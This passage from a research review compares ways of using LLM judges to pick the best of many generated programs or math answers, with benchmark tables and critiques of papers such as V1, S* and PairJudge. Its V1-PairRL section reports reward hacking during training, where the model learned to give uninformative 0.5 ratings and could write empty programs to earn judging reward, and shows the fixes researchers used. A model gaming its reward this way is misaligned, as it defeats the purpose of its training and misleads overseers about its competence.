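| Refinement 2 | B 9–6 C, A 8–6 E, D 5–5 F | B 0.88; C 0.82; A 0.64; E 0.33; D 0.15; F 0.04 |

B and C each won three of their four comparisons, so counting wins would leave them tied. V1 returns B because B's only loss was narrower (7–6) than C's (9–6).

B met E twice, although E had not yet met A, C or D. The paper describes refinement as looking for pairs that have not met, but in its pseudocode this preference only breaks ties between equally close opponents.

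A drawback of the weights is that a heavy win over a weak program counts for more than a narrow win over a strong one. If B had beaten C by 9–8 instead of 9–6, C would have finished first, with 0.93 against 0.83, mostly because of its easy wins over D and F. A Bradley–Terry model would account for the opponents' strength.

With six programs, making 12 comparisons saves little because there are only 15 possible pairs. V1 saves more with 16 programs, using 16, 32 or 48 comparisons instead of the 120 in a round-robin. It makes one call per comparison and doesn't repeat it with the order of the programs swapped, so position bias can affect the result.

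### Gains over rating each program alone

Singh and colleagues compared V1 with single ratings from the same model on the same 1-to-10 scale. They sampled 16 candidates per problem at temperature 0.6. CodeContests is a set of programming contest problems, and v5 and v6 are two date ranges of LiveCodeBench. The last figure in the table comes from their project page.

| Benchmark | Problems | Model | Gain over single ratings | Extra problems solved |
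|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 165 | GPT-OSS-20B | 7.3 points (66.1% to 73.3%) | 12 |
| CodeContests | 165 | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 6.7 points (39.4% to 46.1%) | 11 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 279 | GPT-OSS-20B | 8.6 points | 24 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 279 | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 4.3 points | 12 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 131 | GPT-OSS-20B | 4.6 points | 6 |

V1 had an advantage here, because it could make up to 48 judging calls per problem and single rating made only 16. In a fairer test, both methods had 64 calls in total. V1 generated 16 programs and made 48 comparisons, while single rating generated 32 programs and rated each once. With Qwen3-4B-Instruct, V1 averaged about 45% on the coding benchmarks and single rating about 33%. Singh and colleagues did not use the extra calls to rate the same programs several times, which might have broken many of the ties.

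Ties were a serious problem for single ratings. On one problem, 14 of Qwen's 16 programs were correct, but the model gave 15 of the 16 a perfect 10. One of those 15 read the wrong character at the edge of a substring, and it won the tie because it came first in the list. V1 ranked both faulty programs last.

The gains were largest on hard problems. On the hard part of LiveCodeBench v6, GPT-OSS-20B solved 40.2% with a single sample and 63.9% when V1 used 48 comparisons. The gain was 15.4 points on medium problems and under one point on easy ones, which the model nearly always solved with a single sample. Singh and colleagues say in their conference slides that V1 closed most of the gap to pass@N, the oracle's score, on hard problems, so recovery must have been above 50%. These gains are measured against a random sample, whereas most of the JETTS judges struggled to beat the greedy answer on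 code.

Choosing the pairs carefully seems to help, but the evidence is limited. With 48 comparisons on LiveCodeBench v6, V1 solved 76.3% of the problems, compared with 72.5% for random pairing, a difference of five problems.

V1 also did better there than recursive self-aggregation, in which the model repeatedly merges groups of four solutions into new ones. Merging can destroy correct programs, and as the rounds went on, fewer problems had a correct program anywhere in the pool. V1 selects solutions without changing the pool, so the two methods can also work together, with V1 picking which solutions to merge.

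The method also helped choose patches for real software. Gemini-2.5-Flash wrote eight patches for each of 300 GitHub issues in SWE-bench Lite, then judged them using only the issue and the patches. Choosing the first patch for each issue resolved 79 issues, choosing the patch with the highest individual rating resolved 85, and using V1 to choose resolved 100.

One of the paper's examples casts some doubt on the grading. The problem allows lists of up to 300,000 numbers, and the program marked correct tries every way of cutting the list into three parts. For the longest lists, that means about 45 billion ways, far too many to try within a contest's time limit. Either the tests lacked a large input or the printed program is abridged.

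### Training one model to write and compare

V1-PairRL uses reinforcement learning to train a model in both tasks at once. Singh and colleagues applied it to Qwen3-4B-Instruct with about 24,000 programming problems. The model writes four programs per problem, and tests show which are correct. A correct program earns a reward of 1. The model then compares pairs of these programs and earns a second reward for rating them accurately:

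reward = ½ Σ (1 − |v − y|), counting only programs with |v − y| ≤ 0.2

The rating v is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and y is 1 for a correct program and 0 for a wrong one. Rating a correct program 0.9 and a wrong one 0.1 earns 0.9, while rating both 0.5 earns nothing. Without the 0.2 limit, two ratings of 0.5 always earned 0.5, and the model learned to give these safe but useless ratings.

Joint training can also reward a model for writing bad programs. Empty programs are easy to recognise as wrong, so a model could write them to earn the judging reward. To prevent this, Singh and colleagues trained only on pairs with at least one correct program.

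The table shows how far V1-PairRL leads ordinary reinforcement learning, which used the same number of model outputs, all of them to write programs. In the last column, both models used V1 with 16 candidates and 32 comparisons.

| Benchmark | Lead with one sample | Lead after choosing with V1 |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 2.9 points | 3.6 points |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 2.7 points | 1.9 points |
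| CodeContests | 8.7 points | 8.9 points |

Almost all of the lead is there before the model compares anything. Joint training clearly made the model a better programmer, but these figures are weak evidence that it became a better judge. (It may have improved as a judge too, since better programs leave less room for selection to help.)

V1-PairRL also beat a model trained jointly on single ratings, by 6.5 to 7.3 points. That model also selected its answers by single ratings, so the test does not separate the effect of training from that of the selection method. On CodeContests, about 6 of the 7.3 points were already there in single samples, before any selection.

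The model scored 4.2 to 6.1 points lower when it trained on comparisons of programs that the original model had written in advance than when it trained on comparisons of its own latest programs.

### Repeated verdicts and repairs

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking*, also had a model judge its own programs, but without comparing them. Their system, built on ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B, works in up to 16 parallel threads:

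1. The model writes a program.
2. It judges the program eight times, each time giving its reasoning and a verdict of correct or incorrect.
3. If all eight verdicts are positive, the thread stops. Otherwise the model revises the program using one of the negative verdicts, picked at random, and judges it again, for up to 16 rounds.
4. The system returns the program with the most positive verdicts from any thread or round. If several tie, it prefers the one from the earliest round, because a mistaken verdict can lead the model to spoil a correct program.

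They tested it on 456 difficult contest problems from a benchmark called AetherCode. The figures are approximate.

| Method | Tokens per problem | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| One program | 60,000 | 34% |
| Several programs, no repairs | 160,000 | 45% |
| One thread with repairs | 160,000 | 49% |
| One thread with more repairs | 500,000 | 55% |
| 16 threads of up to 16 rounds | 7.6 million | 61% |

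GPT-5 at high reasoning effort solved about 46%. The full system matched the oracle's score for 16 samples from the underlying model. A method that only selects would have to choose perfectly to match that score, but repairs can produce a correct program even when every first attempt is wrong. The full system used more than 120 times as many tokens as generating a single program.

Zhang and colleagues also tested selection without repairs, using an earlier version of the model. With eight programs per problem, selection scored 43% with one verdict per program and 48% with eight, while the oracle scored 54%. If a single program from that version solved about 34% of problems, as with the later one, the extra verdicts raised recovery from about 45% to 70%. Because a gap remained, they concluded that the main limit was the model's ability to judge, not the number of verdicts. They suggest pairwise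 comparison as a possible addition but did not test it, so it is unclear whether V1 would choose better from the same programs.

Zhang and colleagues' results support V1-PairRL's finding that learning to judge programs makes a model better at writing them. They first trained the model only to judge, on about 160,000 programs with known results. This alone raised its score with a single program per problem from about 20% to 26%. When they then trained it to write programs, it reached about 38%, compared with 33% for a model that had skipped the judging stage.

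### Comparing what the programs do

V1 and Zhang's system both judge code without running it, so the model has to work out the behaviour of each program in its head. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *S\**, gave that part of the job to a computer. Their method, S\*, first writes 16 programs and revises each up to twice, using the results of the few public tests that come with a contest problem. It then selects one:

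1. A model writes some test inputs, and the system runs every program on them.
2. Programs with identical outputs go into one group.
3. For each pair of groups, the system takes one program from each and asks the model for inputs on which the two should differ.
4. The system runs both programs on these inputs, and the model sees the outputs and picks the better program.
5. The group with the most wins supplies the answer, drawn at random from its members.

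With the two longest-word functions from the coding section, the model would still have to think of testing an empty list, but it wouldn't have to trace code or predict an output, because the system would run both functions. The task description shows which result is right.

The main weakness of ordinary generated tests is that the model has to predict the expected output as well as write the input. Li and colleagues compared four ways of choosing among eight programs on LiveCodeBench problems, each applied after the programs had been revised and filtered with the public tests.

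| Model that wrote the programs | Random choice | Comparison by reading | Comparison with outputs | Generated tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 42.3% | 42.3% | 44.5% | 42.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 54.6% | 55.5% | 58.3% | 57.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 54.1% | 56.3% | 57.3% | 55.2% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 64.3% | 68.6% | 69.7% | 65.9% |

Seeing the outputs raised scores by 1.0 to 2.8 points over comparison by reading alone, with an average gain of 1.8. The gain is modest and comes from one run of each experiment, but all four models improved. The paper reports an average of 53.1% for generated tests and concludes that they did not help, but the four scores in the table average 55.3%, 1.5 points better than random choice.

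The complete method gained much more, because it also includes the revisions. On 511 LiveCodeBench problems, it raised GPT-4o mini from 40.9% to 61.3%. Picking from the largest group of programs with matching outputs, a majority vote for code, gave 46.6%. On CodeContests, Li and colleagues also report the oracle's score:

| Model | One sample | S\* | Oracle | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
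| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 1.8% | 10.9% | 12.1% | 88% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 9.7% | 21.8% | 27.9% | 66% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 10.1% | 21.8% | 29.7% | 60% |
| GPT-4o mini | 9.1% | 23.0% | 28.5% | 72% |
| o1-mini | 32.7% | 48.5% | 58.2% | 62% |

These shares make the selection look better than it was. The baseline is one unrevised sample, while S\* chose from revised programs. A random choice among the revised programs would have closed part of the gap.

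Running the programs also makes comparison practical for very large pools. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) used gpt-oss-120b to generate 5,000 programs for each part of each problem at the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics. After grouping programs that gave the same outputs on 100 generated inputs, they entered one program from each group in ten comparisons against random opponents. They then submitted programs from the groups with the most wins.

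| How the system ranked the programs | Score out of 600 |
|---|---|
| Random order | 300 |
| Size of the group | 300 |
| Majority vote on outputs | 314 |
| Wins in comparisons | 447 |

The last score was enough for a gold medal. On problems this hard, correct programs are rare, so the most common behaviour is usually wrong and voting barely improves on chance. Comparisons can still find a correct program in a small group. The system could submit up to 50 programs per problem, as human contestants can, so it didn't have to rank a correct program first.

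The comparison depends on finding inputs that expose a difference between the programs. *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* (2026) found random inputs very inefficient because few of them separate correct programs from wrong ones. Its system, the Agentic Verifier, learns to search for inputs that do by running code over several turns. Using these inputs to choose among solutions worked better than using random inputs or model-written tests.

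### Does a model miss its own mistakes?

A model that misunderstood a problem when writing a program may misunderstand it again when judging. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 models as judges of their own and other models' answers. The nine sets of questions covered mathematics, logic and general knowledge, but not programming. The judges marked each answer separately as correct or incorrect, and Lu and colleagues calculated

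verifier gain = share of accepted answers that are correct − share of all answers that are correct

Suppose half of a model's answers are correct and the judge accepts 90% of those. If it also accepts 40% of the wrong answers, then 69% of the accepted answers are correct, a gain of 19 points. If it accepts 80% of the wrong ones, the gain is only 3 points.

The gain was smallest when models judged their own answers and largest when the judge came from a different model family. Models that were better at solving problems also wrongly accepted more of their own answers. The gains may be small partly because recent reasoning models already check their work as they write. Lu and colleagues found signs of such checking in 96% of the outputs from Qwen3 models, but in only 1–2% of those from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models.

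V1's gains show that a model can still usefully choose among its own programs. Comparison probably helps because a model's leniency towards its own work applies to both programs in a pair. On one problem, only one of Qwen's 16 programs was correct. When the programs were rated individually, the correct one got 8 out of 10 and a wrong one got 10. In V1's pairwise comparisons, the correct one ranked first with a perfect score.

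But comparison does not help when the model has the wrong idea of what the problem asks. Another problem asked for the largest number that appears in exactly one stretch of a given length in a list. Again, only one of the 16 programs was correct, and V1 ranked it last. The program it chose counted every appearance of a number, so a number that appeared twice in the same stretch was wrongly excluded. The model had probably made the same mistake as a judge. (Single ratings gave all 16 programs a 10, and the correct one won only because it was first in the list.)

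In such a case, running the code would show that the two programs give different answers, but a model that misunderstands the task could still prefer the wrong answer.

The summary of the conference version of *V1* reports that most of the gain remains when the judge is a smaller model than the one that wrote the answers, so the method doesn't depend on a model judging itself. Having an equally strong model from another family compare the same programs would test the objection more directly. CodeJudgeBench suggests that switching judges might not help much, since QwQ-32B had nearly as much trouble with Gemini-2.5-Pro's programs as Gemini itself did.

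## Problems with one final answer: tournaments against majority vote

In mathematics, majority vote is an alternative to an LLM judge and needs no judge calls. If a round-robin among ten candidates picks the correct answer no more often than the vote does, its 90 judge calls are wasted.

### The vote in JETTS

Zhou and colleagues computed the majority vote for GSM8K and MATH and concluded that no judge could reliably beat it. SFR-Judge 70B came closest, and the table shows its results on MATH for five of the six generators. A "rescue" in the last column is a problem that the vote gets wrong and the judge gets right.

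| Generator | Greedy | Majority vote | SFR-Judge 70B | Oracle | Rescues needed if the judge spoils 10% of the vote's correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math 7B | 18.66% | 25.68% | 29.68% | 47.21% | 12% of those possible |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 24.70% | 33.08% | 36.71% | 53.47% | 16% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 43.81% | 52.49% | 51.81% | 68.35% | 33% |
| Qwen-2.5 32B | 57.10% | 62.61% | 64.05% | 78.17% | 40% |
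| Qwen-2.5 72B | 62.99% | 69.26% | 68.20% | 82.78% | 51% |

When Llama 8B generated the answers, the judge picked a correct one for 48 more of the 1,324 problems than the vote did. The judge also led by 53 problems with DeepSeek-Math and by 19 with Qwen 32B. The vote led by 9 problems with Llama 70B and by 14 with Qwen 72B, margins small enough to be luck. Of the other eight pairwise judges, only Self-Taught Evaluator 70B beat the vote with any of these generators, by 8 problems with DeepSeek-Math.

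The last column suggests why the vote is harder to beat when the generator is strong. With Llama 8B, the vote is right on 438 problems and misses a correct candidate on another 270. A judge that picks a wrong answer on 10% of the 438 loses about 44 problems, but it can make up for them by finding the correct candidate on some of the 270. With Qwen 72B, a judge with the same error rate loses about 92 problems, and the vote misses a correct candidate on only 179.

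On GSM8K, a judge has little room to improve on the majority vote. With Llama 70B as the generator, the vote solves 1,277 of the 1,319 problems, and only 22 of the rest have a correct candidate. A judge that chose wrong answers on 2% of the problems the vote solves would score below the vote even if it solved all 22. Only the 70B versions of SFR-Judge and Skywork-Critic improved substantially on the vote, and only with the two weakest generators. With Llama 8B as the generator, SFR-Judge scored 93.71%, Skywork-Critic 91.36% and the vote 90.83%.

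A pairwise judge also lacks the information that the vote uses. It reads two solutions at a time, so its input doesn't show, for example, that six of the other eight candidates reached the same number as one of the pair. Zhou and colleagues point out that a language model that only extracted the most common answer could be a very strong reranker on these datasets.

Their conclusion holds for judges from 2024. But the two FARE judges from 2025 chose among the same MATH candidates, and both beat majority vote with all four general models, FARE-20B by 10.7 to 17.8 points and FARE-8B by 0.9 to 2.7. FARE's training on MATH questions may account for part of the larger margin.

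### A judge trained for knockouts

Liu, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *PairJudge RM*, trained a 7B judge to run a knockout tournament among mathematics solutions. It reads two solutions together, reasons about both and marks each correct or incorrect. If it marks only one correct, that one advances. If it marks both correct, one advances at random, and if it marks both incorrect, both are eliminated.

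The tournament pairs only solutions with different final answers, and it stops early once all remaining solutions have the same answer. A common answer still gets one entry for each solution that supports it, so the tournament keeps some of the advantage of majority vote.

To make training data, Liu and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write 24 solutions to each problem and ran knockout tournaments between them with Gemini 1.5 Flash as the judge. The 343,000 tournaments produced 2.2 million comparisons. The researchers kept the 1.3 million in which Gemini was right about both solutions, removed those that broke the required format, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the remaining 432,000.

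The table compares the trained judge with majority vote on MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, and on Olympiad Bench, a harder set of competition problems.

| Generator and candidates | MATH-500, vote | MATH-500, PairJudge | Olympiad Bench, vote | Olympiad Bench, PairJudge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B, 16 | 57.0% | 61.0% | 20.3% | 22.7% |
| Llama-3.1 8B, 64 | 58.8% | 65.6% | 23.3% | 25.5% |
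| Qwen-2.5 7B, 16 | 77.4% | 80.2% | 40.0% | 41.9% |
| Qwen-2.5 7B, 64 | 78.0% | 80.4% | 39.9% | 41.2% |
| Llama-3.1 70B, 16 | 70.2% | 72.2% | 35.6% | 33.9% |
| Llama-3.1 70B, 64 | 73.6% | 77.4% | 36.7% | 37.8% |
| Average, including 32 candidates | 69.4% | 73.0% | 32.8% | 33.9% |

The paper's headline gains of 6.7 points on MATH-500 and 3.9 on Olympiad Bench are measured against the best reward model. Majority vote outscored all eight reward models on both sets, and the judge's gains over it are smaller, at 3.6 and 1.1 points. The vote also beat the judge in two of the nine settings on Olympiad Bench, although Liu and colleagues write that their judge consistently beats the vote. The claimed relative improvement of 40% to 60% on the harder half of MATH-500 is also measured against reward models.

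The judge gained more from larger pools than majority vote did. With Llama 8B on MATH-500, going from 16 to 64 candidates raised majority vote's score by 1.8 points and PairJudge's by 4.6.

Liu and colleagues also trained a judge to mark solutions one at a time, with the same computing budget, questions and solutions. It classified 67.7% of the MATH solutions correctly, compared with 70.4% for the pairwise version, and 56.9% of the Olympiad solutions, compared with 64.2%. Its confidence was a poor basis for ranking. For one problem, it gave scores of 0.0006 and 0.9999 to two nearly identical correct solutions, and picking the solution with the highest score worked less well than majority vote.

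### Five criteria instead of one question

Guan and Du's method, Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments, needs no training. It runs a knockout among eight candidates, and five separate prompts decide each match. On mathematics problems, the prompts ask which solution:

- handles units better
- is more comprehensive and better explained
- has fewer mistakes and calculation errors
- applies knowledge of the field better
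- deals better with edge cases

Each of the five prompts runs in both orders and may return "no preference". The solution with more votes advances, so a solution can win by two votes to one if the other two prompts return no preference. Seven matches with five prompts in two orders take 70 judge calls per problem.

Guan and Du compared the method with the vote and with two reduced versions of itself. One replaces the five criteria with five runs of a general prompt to choose the better solution. The other is BoN-MAV, a method from earlier work that keeps the criteria but shows the judge one solution at a time. The judge approves or rejects each solution on each criterion, and the solution with the most approvals wins. GPT-5-mini judged GPT-5.2's solutions, and Gemini-2.5-Flash judged Gemini-3.1-Pro's. HMMT is the Harvard-MIT tournament, and HLE is a set of multiple-choice questions from Humanity's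 Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions.

| Test and generator | Problems | Majority vote | General comparison, five votes | Separate approvals | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME, GPT-5.2 | 150 | 66.00% | 69.33% | 78.00% | 82.67% |
| HMMT, GPT-5.2 | 93 | 26.88% | 31.18% | 36.56% | 39.78% |
| HLE, GPT-5.2 | 300 | 12.00% | 11.00% | 12.67% | 15.00% |
| AIME, Gemini-3.1-Pro | 150 | 96.67% | 95.33% | 96.67% | 98.00% |
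| HMMT, Gemini-3.1-Pro | 93 | 50.54% | 49.46% | 50.54% | 54.84% |
| HLE, Gemini-3.1-Pro | 300 | 48.00% | 43.33% | 46.33% | 49.67% |

With GPT-5.2 on AIME, the full method solved 124 problems and majority vote solved 99. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is 10.7 to 22.7 percentage points, so the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance. On the chess task in which GPT-5.2 had to supply a legal destination, the full method beat majority vote by 17.3 percentage points. Majority vote scored 52.67%, lower than a single answer, because the model's most common answer was often illegal.

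Gains were much smaller with Gemini-3.1-Pro. Of the 93 HMMT problems, the general judge solved 46, the vote 47 and the full method 51. Across five redraws of the bracket, the full method solved between 50 and 54. The general judge's deficit of one problem, or 1.1 points, means nothing by itself, but with this generator it also fell below the vote on AIME, the chess task and HLE, where it lost by 14 problems. Adding an ordinary pairwise judge to a strong generator seems to have lowered accuracy somewhat, while using 70 calls per problem.

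### What each reduced version isolates

The general comparison uses the same judge model, tournament and number of calls as the full method. Only the questions given to the judge differ, so the gap between the two results shows how much the five criteria add. With GPT-5.2 on AIME, that gap is 20 problems.

The separate approvals use the same criteria and judge model as the full method but no comparisons, so the gap between the two estimates what comparing adds. On AIME the gap is seven problems, with a confidence interval of 1.3 to 10.7 points. On HMMT it is three problems, and the interval includes zero. Some of the gap could come from extra judging, because the comparisons take 70 calls and the approvals take only 40.

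So the criteria mattered more than the pairing. In all six rows of the table, approving solutions one at a time by five criteria scored higher than comparing them with a general question. Guan and Du did not run a fourth version, with general approvals of single solutions, which would have shown what comparison adds when there are no criteria.

### Why five votes from one prompt share their errors

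A majority vote among judges works best when their errors are independent. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) states the assumption behind it. Given the true answer, the probability of a set of verdicts is the product of the probabilities of the separate verdicts:

P(v₁, …, v₅ | truth) = P(v₁ | truth) × … × P(v₅ | truth)

Under this assumption, a vote with suitable weights is the best way to combine the verdicts. The paper argues that the assumption fits LLM judges increasingly badly because their errors are correlated.

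Five runs of one prompt are an extreme case because they differ only in the random choice of words. If the judge accepts a wrong step once, it will probably accept it again.

Suppose a judge is right 90% of the time on four fifths of all pairs and always wrong on the rest. A single verdict is then right 72% of the time. A majority of five verdicts on the same pair is right 79% of the time, and more votes can't raise this above 80%. If the errors were independent, a majority of five would be right 86% of the time.

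Different criteria can lead the judge to focus on different parts of a solution. Guan and Du show a match on an AIME geometry problem about a chord of a circle. The wrong solution wrongly squared a ratio, then added two chord lengths as if they lay on one line. With three of the five prompts, the judge preferred the correct solution. With the prompt about units it abstained, and with the one about edge cases it accepted the squared ratio. If a judge with a general prompt had accepted that ratio once, it could easily have done so in all five runs.

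The experiment doesn't prove that variety helped, because a single good prompt might account for part of the gain. One of the five prompts is explicitly about mistakes, whereas the general prompt is only about which solution is better. Guan and Du removed prompts one at a time and found that accuracy rose with the number of prompts and that no single prompt was responsible for most of the increase, which is evidence for variety. Running the prompt about mistakes five times would be a more direct test.

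### Cost and limits

With eight candidates, the full method's 70 calls contain 140 solutions, while the 40 separate approval calls contain 40. If the solutions are much longer than the question, the judge reads about 3.5 times as much text with the full method, and this ratio approaches four as the number of candidates grows. The approval calls can also all run at once, unlike the rounds of a knockout.

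With 16 candidates, a better selector could have gained little on GPT-5.2's mathematics. On AIME, the full method solved 128 problems and missed a correct candidate on only two, while the other 20 had no correct candidate. On HMMT, it missed a correct candidate on one problem. Further progress on those problems has to come from the generator. A better selector had more to gain on HLE, where the method missed a correct candidate on 41 of 300 questions with Gemini and 38 with GPT-5.2.

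Guan and Du did not test code, summaries or long-form writing. They expect the method to do well on open-ended tasks, mainly because of its results on choosing the best chess move. But a chess engine can score any move exactly, and no comparable tool exists for essays. Most of their judges also came from the same model family as the generator.

The criteria can also be used to select concise solutions, which a vote on final answers cannot do. Guan and Du added a sixth prompt for conciseness and gave it three votes. The chosen AIME solutions became 13% shorter with Gemini and 16% shorter with GPT-5.2. Across all the weights they tried on AIME and HMMT, accuracy never fell by more than three problems.

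### Counting and comparing together

Since votes and comparisons use different evidence, a system can combine them. Joint Consistency, which Yao and colleagues published in May 2026, scores each distinct final answer instead of each solution. In the simpler of its two main versions, the score of answer a is

score(a) = μ × Σ h(i) + Σ_b average P(i beats j)

The first sum runs over the solutions i that give answer a, and h(i) is the judge's separate rating of solution i, from 0 to 1. The second sum adds, for each competing answer b, the average probability that a solution with answer a beats one with answer b. The number μ sets the balance between the two sums. Without the comparisons, the formula reduces to a vote weighted by the ratings, or to an ordinary majority vote if every h(i) is set to 1.

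The first section's example shows how the parts interact. Three of ten candidates gave the correct answer, 40, and four gave 30. Suppose the judge rates each solution as shown and gives 40 a 0.7 probability of beating 30, 0.8 of beating 60 and 0.9 of beating 50. It also gives 30 a 0.6 probability against 60 and 0.7 against 50, and 60 a 0.6 probability against 50. With μ = 0.5, the scores are:

| Answer | Votes | Rating of each solution | Weighted vote | Comparison points | Combined score |
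|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 3 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 2.4 | 3.3 |
| 30 | 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| 60 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 50 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

The plain vote and the weighted vote both return 30. The comparisons are enough to reverse that result because the extra solution that gives 30 does not increase that answer's comparison points.

The other version subtracts a penalty when solutions with the same answer fare differently against the same opponent. Neither version was consistently better. The results below are for the version with the penalty.

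Yao and colleagues tested it on AIME 2025 with 64 solutions per problem from one generator and GPT-OSS-20B as the judge:

| Generator | Majority vote | Weighted vote | Joint Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 77.0% | 81.4% | 86.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 80.2% | 83.4% | 90.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 83.1% | 88.4% | 93.5% |

On average, the separate ratings scored 4.3 points higher than the majority vote, and the comparisons added another 5.8. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the combined gain of 10.1 points is about three problems. When DeepSeek-R1-8B judged its own solutions, the gain over the majority vote was 4.0 points.

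CruxEval-O, a larger test with 800 questions, gives firmer support. Each question asks what a short Python function will return for a given input, so the answers can be matched even though the subject is code. With 24 solutions per question from Qwen3-Coder-30B, majority vote scored 76.4%, the weighted vote 78.1% and Joint Consistency 80.5%. Joint Consistency's lead over the weighted vote grew from 0.4 points with four solutions to 2.4 points with 24.

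The comparisons added much less when many different models had supplied the solutions. Yao and colleagues sampled half of the available solutions to four competitions, each with solutions from 15 to 58 models. Joint Consistency scored 94.3% to 100%, compared with 93.3% to 98.2% for the plain vote. It matched the weighted vote on three competitions and beat it by 2.0 points on the fourth. Almost all of the difference came from the five hardest problems in each competition. The formula may partly explain the smaller gain. The weighted vote grows with the size of the pool but the comparison points don't, so comparisons in a large pool can only decide close votes.

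Comparing every answer with every other can also be worse than comparing a few. On eight especially hard problems, Yao and colleagues left out the ratings and compared only the most common answers, using 80% of the available solutions. With the top four answers, accuracy was 85.6% and judging cost $1.85. With the top 20, accuracy fell to 63.1% and the cost rose to $38.75, while the weighted vote scored about the same for $0.83. Eight problems are too few to find the best cut-off, but it makes sense that adding rare answers would hurt, because most of them are wrong and each gives the judge another chance to prefer a wrong answer.

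A strict cut-off fails when the generators are weak, because the correct answer may be rare. Among solutions from the ten weakest models on AIME 2025, the correct answer appeared for 22 of the 30 problems but was among the four most common for only 17. Comparing the top four answers gave 50.7% accuracy, slightly less than the weighted vote's 51.6%. Comparing the top eight, which included the correct answer for all 22 of those problems, gave 61.3%.
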